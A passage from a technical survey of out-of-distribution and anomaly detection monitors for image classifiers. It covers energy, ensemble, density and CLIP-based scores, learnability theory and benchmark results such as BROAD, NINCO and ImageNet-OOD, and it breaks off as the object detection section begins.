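Keeping the size of the logits helps only if anomalies tend to produce smaller ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the usual training loss lowers the energy of the training data. It doesn't directly constrain the energy of other inputs, so an anomaly can have low energy too. Raw logits also differ between classes for reasons unrelated to the input. For example, if a classifier's "truck" logit is always somewhat high, images that resemble trucks will look more normal than they should. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for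 this by subtracting each class's average logit on normal data before computing the energy.

The sign of a score is easy to get wrong. An energy monitor uses the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is never lower than the largest logit and at most $\log K$ higher for $K$ classes (2.3 for ten classes). A monitor that uses the largest logit should therefore rank inputs in much the same way. Azeem and colleagues tested both on a network for handwritten digits. On digits with inverted colours, the largest logit had an AUROC of 79% and energy had 21%. The two figures add up to 100% for all five kinds of anomaly in their summary table, as they would if one score had its sign reversed. Until someone checks this, the table is a weak basis for ranking monitors.

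### Scores from disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If the networks learned the same thing from the training data, they should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. Dropout allows a similar comparison with only one network. Each pass through the network switches off a different random set of units, and the monitor compares the results of several passes. Both methods take several times the computation of a single prediction.

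For a classifier, the entropy $H$ measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ out of $M$ members, and $\bar{p}$ the average prediction. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I.$$

The sum is the members' average uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is their disagreement. Suppose two members must choose between "cat" and "dog". If both output 50% for each label, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one outputs 90% "cat" and the other 90% "dog", the average prediction is again 50% for each label, so the total is still 0.69, but 0.37 of it is disagreement. A blurred pet might produce the first result and an unfamiliar animal the second. When the output is a number, the variance of the members' answers measures their disagreement.

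Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. They argue that with unlimited training data, the ensemble would converge to a single model, leaving no disagreement even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, and detection got worse with more training data. But that layer was linear and used fixed features, which leaves few ways to fit the data. Large networks can agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere, so their disagreement may not vanish.

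### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Most of these monitors learn only from normal data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigates when that can be enough. The paper assumes a classifier with $K$ labels and gives all anomalies the extra label $K+1$. The learner receives $n$ normal examples. After deployment, inputs come from a mixture of $D_{in}$, the distribution of normal inputs, and $D_{out}$, the distribution of anomalous inputs.

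The learner does not have access to $D_{out}$, so the theory considers a whole collection of possible pairs $(D_{in}, D_{out})$. OOD detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R(h)\big] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every pair in it. Here $S$ is the training sample, $R$ is the expected error in service, and $\inf_h R(h)$ is the lowest error that any available detector $h$ could reach. In words, more normal data must bring the algorithm close to the best possible detector, whichever anomalies occur.

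Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for all pairs, because normal and anomalous inputs may overlap. For example, suppose normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in service are anomalies. In world A the anomalies lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and in world B between 0.1 and 0.3. The best rule in world A rejects everything between 0.5 and 0.7. It catches every anomaly but wrongly rejects a fifth of the normal inputs, for an overall error of 10%. Rejecting everything between 0.1 and 0.3 does equally well in world B.

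But the training data look the same in both worlds, so the learner has to use one rule for both. If it rejects both intervals, its error rate is 20% in each world, and no other rule gets below 20% in both, however much normal data it collects.

Ruling out overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable either. For detectors made of fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it guarantees little for realistic amounts of data. They also conclude that OOD detection is learnable for images when the anomalies clearly differ from the normal images in both content and style, as far OOD inputs do. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

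Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions help. They also relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, which means engineers cannot calculate it in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable in the relaxed sense | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
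|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
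| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex and has a density | Yes | No |

If no gap separates normal inputs from anomalies, a finite sample cannot settle whether the space between two training examples is normal or anomalous. A gap of $\tau$ means that every input within $\tau$ of a training example must be normal. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts only the inputs that cannot be anomalies given the sample, which here are those within $\tau$ of a training example. This makes it a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k=1$. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the normal region.

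Filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. If a monitor divides the range of each of ten features into ten parts, there are ten billion combinations. Real data usually occupy only a few of them, which is one reason to measure distances between features instead of raw pixels.

These are worst-case results, so a monitor can still work well on the anomalies that actually occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that published methods may do well partly because popular benchmarks have a gap between the normal and anomalous images. If so, the guarantee would be weakest for near-OOD inputs.

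### Why density models can prefer anomalies

A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of the training data at $x$. The obvious anomaly score is $S(x) = -\log p(x)$, which is high where the estimated density is low. The score needs no labels and seems to measure unfamiliarity directly.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that density models can give anomalous inputs a higher density than the kind of data they were trained on. Three types of model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, as did a model trained on faces. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a model trained on small pictures of clothes reached an AUROC of 99.8% on house numbers but 16.5% on handwritten digits. The second figure means that the model scored a random digit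 as more normal than a random garment about five times out of six.

The 2018 paper traces the effect in part to the data's mean and variance. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of the 3,072 values in a normal image varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The anomalies are flatter, greyer images whose values also vary around 0, but with a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, each value $v$ adds $-v^2/2$ to the log density, which averages −0.5 for normal images and −0.125 for the anomalies. Over all 3,072 values, an anomaly's log density is on average about 1,152 higher than a normal image's, even though the model fits the normal images perfectly.

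An image with every value at 0 has the highest density, yet nearly all normal images lie about 55 units from it, since $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Some researchers therefore propose checking whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. A monitor could reject images whose distance from the all-zero image is far from 55. Li and colleagues reply that the choice of measurement is arbitrary. If the monitor instead checked the average pixel value, which is close to 0 for normal images, the all-zero image would look typical.

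*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) puts more weight on estimation error. Many density models fit the training data about equally well but differ on other inputs, and ordinary training selects only one of them. The paper instead uses a distribution of models, much as an ensemble does.

Li and colleagues argue that a better density estimate would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is an anomaly depends on the ratio of its density among anomalies to its density among normal inputs, and a density model estimates only the latter. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that uses the correct density of the normal data has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it flags very low values as well as high ones. A badly wrong model,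 centred far below 0, scores higher values as more anomalous and has an AUROC of 92.1%.

They found a similar effect in real data. They modeled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian distribution per class, as the Mahalanobis monitor does, and then deliberately made the shapes of the distributions less accurate. As the fit worsened, detection of new classes steadily improved. Estimation error cannot explain this improvement, though it may well contribute to the failures of density models.

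The density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a sensor's readings have the density $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. Then a reading of 0.01 has a density of 0.99 and a reading of 5 has a density of 0.007, so 5 looks more anomalous. If an engineer records the logarithm of each reading instead, the densities become 0.010 and 0.034, and 0.01 looks more anomalous. The ratio in Bayes' rule does not change with the scale.

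Correcting the scores can improve detection of some inputs but worsen it for others. On the clothes model, an established correction called a likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 16.5% to 86.4% but lowered it for house numbers from 99.8% to 54.6%. The 2022 paper's own method stayed above 88% on all eight test sets, though the paper's choice of test sets may favour it.

### Uncertainty and distance are not the same as being OOD

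Li and colleagues make a similar objection to monitors that use a classifier. A feature monitor measures how far an input's activations are from those seen in training, and an output monitor measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

One argument against feature monitors is that training doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that would separate anomalous inputs from its training classes. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost completely overlapped. The Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

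Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of larger networks contain by training a linear classifier on both normal and anomalous features, which no real monitor could do. Even with the largest network they tried, which had trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from images of new classes was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear separation at one layer. A more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might do better.

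Real monitors did worse than this reference, partly because they measure distance along many features that are irrelevant to the anomaly. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between sets of anomalies, and choosing them required examples of those anomalies.

Output monitors failed in two ways. First, classifiers were often uncertain about normal images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and when Li and colleagues compared these with images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Second, classifiers were often confident about anomalies. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" as confidently as real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of anomalies, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted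 66.5% of anomalies on average.

An obvious solution is to train on examples of anomalies. One version adds a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier for keyboards and porcupines with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice. Energy monitors can also learn from anomalies, by training the network to give normal inputs an energy below $m_{in}$ and anomalies one above $m_{out}$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result is

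$$E^*(x) = m_{out} - p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{out} - m_{in}),$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the normal data rather than from the training anomalies. This is much closer to the quantity that Li and colleagues want monitors to estimate. However, it describes only the anomalies used in training, and those in service may be different.

Training on anomalies can also make the model less useful. In outlier exposure, engineers train the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.

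### Rejecting errors instead of anomalies

Some of Li and colleagues' objections no longer apply if a monitor only has to reject inputs outside the model scope, as Guérin and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. An alarm is useful when a classifier is uncertain about a photograph of several objects and misclassifies it, even though the photograph is in-distribution.

The same applies to one of Li and colleagues' experiments with text. They tested a publicly available language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test data was SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal pairs, the monitors also accepted 95% or more of the SNLI pairs, so they failed completely at OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may label many of its pairs correctly, and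 a monitor meant to catch errors should accept those pairs.

Having the monitor reject errors instead of anomalies does not help with confident mistakes. If a classifier with no dog class labels a dog "truck" with high confidence, the monitor should reject the prediction under either goal. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so the two goals are the same for new classes, and the lack of training examples remains just as much of a problem. Errors on familiar inputs are easier to study, because labelled test images provide examples of both right and wrong predictions.

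In most of Guérin and colleagues' 18 tests with new classes, even a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share missed depends on how common new classes are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the classifier is right on 93.7% of the rest, as their classifier was on CIFAR-10. The classifier then makes about 62 errors on familiar inputs and 10 on new classes, so a perfect OOD detector catches only about 14% of the errors.

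The two positions are compatible if operators treat detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate goals. Uncertainty about the label is a sensible sign of errors on ambiguous inputs, and Li and colleagues' evidence mainly concerns its use as a sign of unfamiliar ones. But neither position offers a way to catch a confident mistake on an object whose features look ordinary. That requires information from another source, such as a second sensor or a model trained on a wider range of images.

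### Which results apply beyond classification

Dario and colleagues note that most of these scores were designed for image classifiers and few exist for object detection. The table shows what has to change for each task.

| Score | Object detection | Segmentation | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | Unchanged, for the whole image | Unchanged, for the whole image | Needs properties suited to the input |
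| Reconstruction error | Can be computed for each region | Can be computed for each pixel | Unchanged |
| Mahalanobis distance | One score per box | One score per pixel | One average for all data, as there are no classes |
| Nearest neighbour and box abstraction | One score or decision per box | One score or decision per pixel | Unchanged |
| Softmax and energy | One score per box | One score per pixel | Not available without logits |
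| Disagreement | Boxes must first be matched between members | One score per pixel | Variance of the predicted numbers |

If the detector draws no box around an object, only a monitor that also examines the rest of the image can react to it.

The learnability results differ in how much they assume about the task. Part of Fang and colleagues' theory measures error using $K$ class labels, so that part has no direct counterpart in regression. Their AUROC results use only the distributions of the inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri don't use class labels, so their results apply to any task where an anomaly is an unfamiliar input, but not where it is a familiar input with a wrong number attached. The failures of density models also don't depend on labels and can occur in any task.

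Li and colleagues' argument about features probably also applies to other tasks, though their experiments cover only classifiers and generative models. A network that estimates distance does not need to distinguish a deer from a pedestrian if both are equally far away. The resulting overlap in their features may do no harm, because the estimate can be right for both. The goal of rejecting errors applies to every task, but numerical outputs require a tolerance that sets how large a deviation counts as an error.

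Both learnability papers also assume that the training examples are independent of one another, but successive video frames and sensor readings are not. An hour of video from a car's camera at ten frames a second contains 36,000 images, but if the car spends most of that hour in a traffic jam, the images show very little of what it will encounter on the road.

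## Experiments on image classification

The theory suggests that no single score will be best for every anomaly, and experiments on image classifiers support this. They also show how much the ranking of monitors depends on the test images.

### Five kinds of anomaly on ImageNet

The BROAD benchmark uses ImageNet as normal data and twelve sets of images to cover its five kinds of anomaly. The images of new classes come from three existing collections (iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O), and the four corruptions are applied at the highest of five strengths. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing scores on two pretrained classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, without giving the monitors any anomalies to learn from.

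The table shows some of the AUROCs in per cent. All columns except the last are for the Vision Transformer. The monitor ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that is usually small for normal images. The ensemble is Guille-Escuret and colleagues' own method, in the version built for each network.

| Monitor | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several labels | Average | Average, ResNet-50 |
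|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 | 73.9 |

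ViM detects new classes very well but is close to chance on adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance over all layers is the best existing score for adversarial images and corruptions. But its AUROC on photographs with several objects is 26.1%, so it scores such a photograph as more normal than an ordinary one about three times out of four. Mahalanobis distance at the last layer has the best average of the existing scores with the Vision Transformer, but the third-worst with the ResNet-50.

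Results vary widely within each kind of anomaly, which the averages don't show. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed an attack called PGD against the Vision Transformer itself, energy had an AUROC of 25.2% on the resulting images. When they computed it against the ResNet-50 and showed those images to the Vision Transformer, energy reached 63.7%. The first score is probably low because a successful attack gives the wrong label a large logit, which makes the image look normal to an output monitor. Mahalanobis distance at the last layer still reached 78.5% on the first set.

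Among the sets of new classes, ImageNet-O is unusually hard for the ResNet-50. With that network, the softmax score reached 88.3% on iNaturalist and 84.9% on OpenImage-O but only 28.6% on ImageNet-O. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) explains that ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. The set therefore selects for images that the softmax score gets wrong on that kind of network. With the Vision Transformer, the softmax score reached 82.3% on ImageNet-O.

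Guille-Escuret and colleagues also checked whether the monitors reacted to several objects in a photograph or just to its source. They took 2,000 other photographs from the same source, each with only one of the known objects. The softmax score's AUROC was 71.9% for the photographs with several objects but 53.2% for these, so the number of objects explains most of the effect.

Their ensemble computes eight scores for each image and estimates how common that combination is among normal images that the classifier gets right. It can therefore flag an image whose scores are each ordinary but rarely occur together. It is seldom the best monitor for any one kind of anomaly, but it never does very badly with the Vision Transformer. The full version takes about 11.5 times as long as the Vision Transformer's prediction alone. A version with five fast scores adds only 25% to the prediction time and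 still averages 82.7%, so it is more practical for most systems. The gain is much smaller with the ResNet-50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report an improvement of about 4 percentage points over a monitor called ReAct, but another existing monitor, SHE, averaged 71.9%, only 2 points below the ensemble.

### Spotting anomalies and rejecting errors

Guérin and colleagues tested whether the monitor that best detects OOD inputs is also the best at rejecting wrong predictions. They used three collections of small images as normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each collection with nine anomalous sets: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each pairing, for a total of 54 tests.

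The experiments compared six monitors: Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction, softmax, energy, softmax with ReAct, and energy with ReAct. ReAct cuts off unusually high activations before the score is computed. Each monitor received two scores on the same images, one for separating normal from anomalous inputs and one for separating right from wrong predictions. A statistical test then compared every pair of monitors over the 54 results.

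The monitors ranked differently at catching wrong predictions than at catching OOD inputs. Box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of wrong predictions, but it did not stand out in the same way on OOD inputs. ReAct's benefit was also clearest when the goal was to reject errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD tests are not reliable for choosing a monitor to reject errors. The evidence is good for these six monitors, but the statistical tests do not measure how strongly performance on the two goals is related. For every monitor with an adjustable threshold, Guérin and colleagues also chose the best threshold using the correct answers, which an operator would not have.

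Guille-Escuret and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On BROAD's adversarial and corrupted images, monitors that detected the changes well also detected the resulting errors well. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of images. For their error test, they compared altered images that the classifier got wrong with normal images that it got right. They left out altered images that it got right and normal images that it got wrong, the two groups where detecting changes conflicts with detecting errors.

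A separate test measured how well the monitors detect ordinary ImageNet errors. With the Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis distance over all layers had an AUROC of 99.1% for errors on corrupted images but 54.9% for errors on normal ones. The softmax score had 95.8% and 89.2%, respectively. Softmax would therefore be the better choice for a system that mostly sees clear photographs, although it is much worse at recognising corruption.

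### Three monitors and a small classifier

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues built a benchmark of 79 test sets and used it to compare three monitors, one for each place a monitor can get its data. The input monitor reconstructs the image, the feature monitor is a box abstraction, and the output monitor is ODIN, which rescales the softmax confidence. The classifier was LeNet, a small traditional network, and the normal images were German traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs.

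They mainly used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a monitor is always right, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong. These are some of the results:

| Normal images | Anomalies | Reconstruction | Box abstraction | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
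| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | Adversarial changes | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial changes | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Most values are close to 0, and a statistical test over all the sets found no significant difference between the monitors. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor was good at detecting snow but worse than chance at detecting fog. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was reversed. Even "weather" is therefore too broad a category to predict whether this monitor will work.

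The monitors also worsened performance on normal images, where they rejected many correct predictions. On German signs, the coefficient was 0.96 for the classifier alone and 0.64 with the best of the three monitors. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

The thresholds may explain part of this poor result. Ferreira and colleagues ran ODIN at a temperature of 1,000, which pushes all the confidence values close to one divided by the number of classes. With 43 kinds of sign, that is 0.0233, and their threshold was 0.0237. Because the values are so close together, a tiny shift in the threshold can change the decision for a large share of the images. An AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, would have shown how good the score itself was.

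The paper's false alarm rates also need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10 with heavy snow, box abstraction has a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, and a precision of 14%. A monitor with these two rates puts every image in the positive class, so its precision equals the share of positive images in the test set. The large majority of this set was snowy images, so the 14% must be the normal ones. The monitor therefore seems to have accepted every image, whereas Ferreira and colleagues say its problem was too many false alarms. The coefficients in the table are the same whichever class counts as positive.

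### Normal objects in anomalous test sets

A test of new classes requires anomalous images that contain none of the normal classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for ImageNet by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes. The share was 57.0% in Species, 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the plant photographs from iNaturalist (2.5%) had few such images.

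Some of these images come from classes that overlap by definition, like the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Other images contain a normal object by accident, such as a zebra in the texture class "striped".

This contamination can make a better model look worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The Vision Transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence, so the softmax monitor accepts the image and the test counts a missed anomaly. The weaker ResNet-50 does not recognise anything with confidence, so its monitor rejects the image and the test counts a correct detection.

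Removing the contaminated images improved the measured performance of both monitors, Mahalanobis distance more than the softmax score. Bitterwolf and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of anomalies accepted. On Places, cleaning lowered this share by 19.6 percentage points for the softmax score and 26.3 for Mahalanobis distance. On Species, it lowered the share by 25.6 and 33.2 points, respectively.

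They then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked every image themselves. On NINCO, many of the eleven monitoring methods they tried did not consistently improve on the softmax score across networks. They also made simple artificial images to imitate problems such as a camera failure. Surprisingly many monitors had trouble with these, including some that worked well on natural photographs, so a monitor that does well on NINCO still needs to be tested on camera failures.

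Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about unrelated images, detected anomalies almost perfectly on many CIFAR-10 tests but struggled at ImageNet's scale. They attribute the success on CIFAR-10 to an overlap between the unrelated training images and the test anomalies. This is plausible, but contamination of the test set may also explain some of the drop. They took their large-scale new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found normal objects in 42% of the images in its hard part and 53% in its easy part.

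### New classes or a new style

NINCO's photographs mostly come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a monitor might react to a difference in style instead of the new class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this difference by taking new classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand classes and was gathered in the same way.

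They first removed classes that include a normal class or belong to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the labels for these overlap in irregular ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six hours reviewing the images. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The review averaged less than a second per image, so more normal objects may remain in the background than in NINCO, but the set is larger and closer to ImageNet in style.

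On this set, newer monitors were hardly better than softmax at detecting new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine monitors on 13 networks and compared new classes with known classes in an unfamiliar style. The newer monitors reacted more strongly to the change of style, even when the two groups were equally far from ImageNet by an independent measure. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged, but ViM and ReAct scored the image as much more anomalous. The monitors also reacted strongly to changes in appearance when the network was untrained and had random weights, so that reaction cannot come from knowledge of the classes.

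They also explain why newer monitors had done better on earlier benchmarks. Suppose the classifier labels a blurry photograph of a truck "ship" with low confidence, and the softmax score flags the photograph. The alarm is correct in a test of errors, but it counts as a false alarm in a test of new classes because trucks are a normal class. A newer monitor that accepts the photograph therefore gets a better AUROC in the test of new classes, even if it catches no more new classes than the softmax score does.

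This agrees with BROAD's figures for errors on normal images, where softmax did much better than energy and ViM. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky cite four earlier works, including Guérin and colleagues', as finding that no newer monitor beats softmax at rejecting errors. That claim is slightly too strong, since Guérin and colleagues found some benefit from ReAct.

### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Scores on the standard tests have continued to rise. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information that most monitors discard. Just before its last layer, a network such as ResNet-50 has a small grid of activations for each feature and usually keeps only the average of each grid. Catalyst also uses the maximum or the spread of the values in each grid. It cuts off extreme values, adds up the rest over all features and multiplies an existing score by the total. Suppose the existing score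 is the log-sum-exp, which is 10 for a normal image and 9 for an anomaly. If their totals are 300 and 200, the products are 3,000 and 1,800, which are much easier to separate than 10 and 9.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average AUROC over four common sets of new classes was 82.8% for softmax, 87.1% for energy and 95.3% for SCALE, the best earlier method in the comparison. Catalyst combined with ReAct reached 96.2%. At the usual threshold, this combination accepted 17.0% of anomalies, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. On the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the gain over SCALE was marginal.

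The 17.0% may be lower than it should be. If the four sets are the common choice of iNaturalist, SUN (another collection of scenes), Places and Textures, many of the "anomalies" show normal objects. A monitor that accepted 95% of such images would accept at least 57% of Places and 24% of Textures, so its average over the four sets would be about 20% even if it caught everything else. A lower figure suggests that the monitor rejects some pictures of normal classes, perhaps because they come from a different source.

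Catalyst's main results cover only new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a recent paper by Jaziri and colleagues, introduces a monitor called DISC and tests it on more kinds of anomaly. DISC adds noise to an image at several strengths, restores the image each time with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy and restored versions using several measures of pixels, structure and texture. With ImageNet as normal data, the anomalies were new classes, corrupted images, hard photographs of known classes, CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits. DISC's average AUROC was 74.0%, compared with 47.8% to 65.3% for ten older scores. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, however, DISC scored 82.6%, slightly below Mahalanobis distance at 84.2%.

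DISC's measurements can also help identify the kind of anomaly. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind from the ImageNet test identified the right kind 62% of the time using DISC's measurements, compared with 34% using the ten older scores combined. Training the network requires examples of the anomalies, and DISC's repeated restoration takes much more computing than an ordinary score.

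Cleaner tests are also coming into use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets, along with ImageNet-A, which contains known classes under covariate shift.

### Comparing images with class names

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the internet, allows a different kind of monitor. It turns each image or piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching images and captions close together. An engineer can therefore make a classifier from class names alone, by comparing an image's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the phrase whose list is closest.

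The simplest monitor applies softmax to these similarities and flags an image if no class name stands out. A more effective version also compares the image with names outside the label list. Let $s_i$ be the similarity between image $x$ and name $i$, $N$ the set of normal names and $O$ the set of other names. One such score is

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in N} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in N} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j \in O} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

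where $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.22 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.29 to "fox", and $\tau$ is 0.01. With only the two normal names, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. Adding "fox" to the other names makes the anomaly score 0.99, so the monitor rejects the picture.

The monitor only needs some name that fits the new object better than the normal class names do, so the operator doesn't have to predict that a fox will appear. Some methods choose thousands of dictionary words that are far in meaning from the normal class names, and others use a language model to suggest names.

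*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP monitors significantly outperform monitors for image-only networks on ImageNet. The newest results on easier tests are nearly perfect. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a monitor with added outlier names was tested on anomalies consisting of nature photographs, scenes and textures. Its average AUROC was 98.4% when the normal classes were 200 kinds of bird and 99.97% when they were car models. An earlier method scored within 0.1 points of these figures, so the test can no longer distinguish the two methods.

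CLIP's training images come from across the internet and probably include most of the "new" classes, often with their names, so these results do not show that CLIP can recognise a class absent from its training data. This broad training is useful in deployment, because a monitor trained on images of foxes can flag a fox when the classifier was trained without them. It may not help with a newly discovered disease or a machine part that has no common name.

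The method is also unlikely to flag a known object in poor conditions. A truck in fog may still match "truck" better than any other name, and a monitor for new classes should accept it. If the monitor is used with a separate classifier that fails in fog, the operator needs another check for those errors.

### How the mix of anomalies changes the ranking

BROAD's overall average weights its five kinds of anomaly equally, but a real system will encounter them in different proportions. As long as the normal images stay the same, the AUROC for any mix is the average of the AUROCs for the separate kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the anomalies.

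For the Vision Transformer, whether ViM or Mahalanobis distance over all layers is the better monitor depends on the mix of new classes and corruptions among the anomalies. If 90% of the anomalies at a site were new classes and 10% were corruptions, ViM would have an AUROC of 94.2% and Mahalanobis distance 89.8%. If 10% were new classes and 90% were corruptions, ViM would have 81.4% and Mahalanobis distance 94.9%. ViM is better only if new classes make up more than about 71% of the anomalies. These figures assume the same proportions within each kind of anomaly as in BROAD.

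None of these experiments measured how often each kind of anomaly occurs in service. Their results can be used to rank monitors for a given kind and strength of anomaly, but operators need their own records to weight those rankings by frequency. Strength matters too, because BROAD applies all its corruptions at the maximum, while a camera in service will record light snow more often than the heaviest.

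## Experiments on object detection

Most monitors score only the boxes that the detector predicts, so they cannot flag an unknown object that gets no box. Experiments on object detection therefore need to measure both how often unknown objects get a box and how often the monitor flags those boxes.

### From candidate boxes to retained boxes

Montoya and colleagues, who built the benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan*, tested three common designs of detector: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. All three reduce a large number of candidate boxes to a few, in roughly these steps:

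1. The network proposes about a thousand candidate boxes, each with a confidence for every known class.
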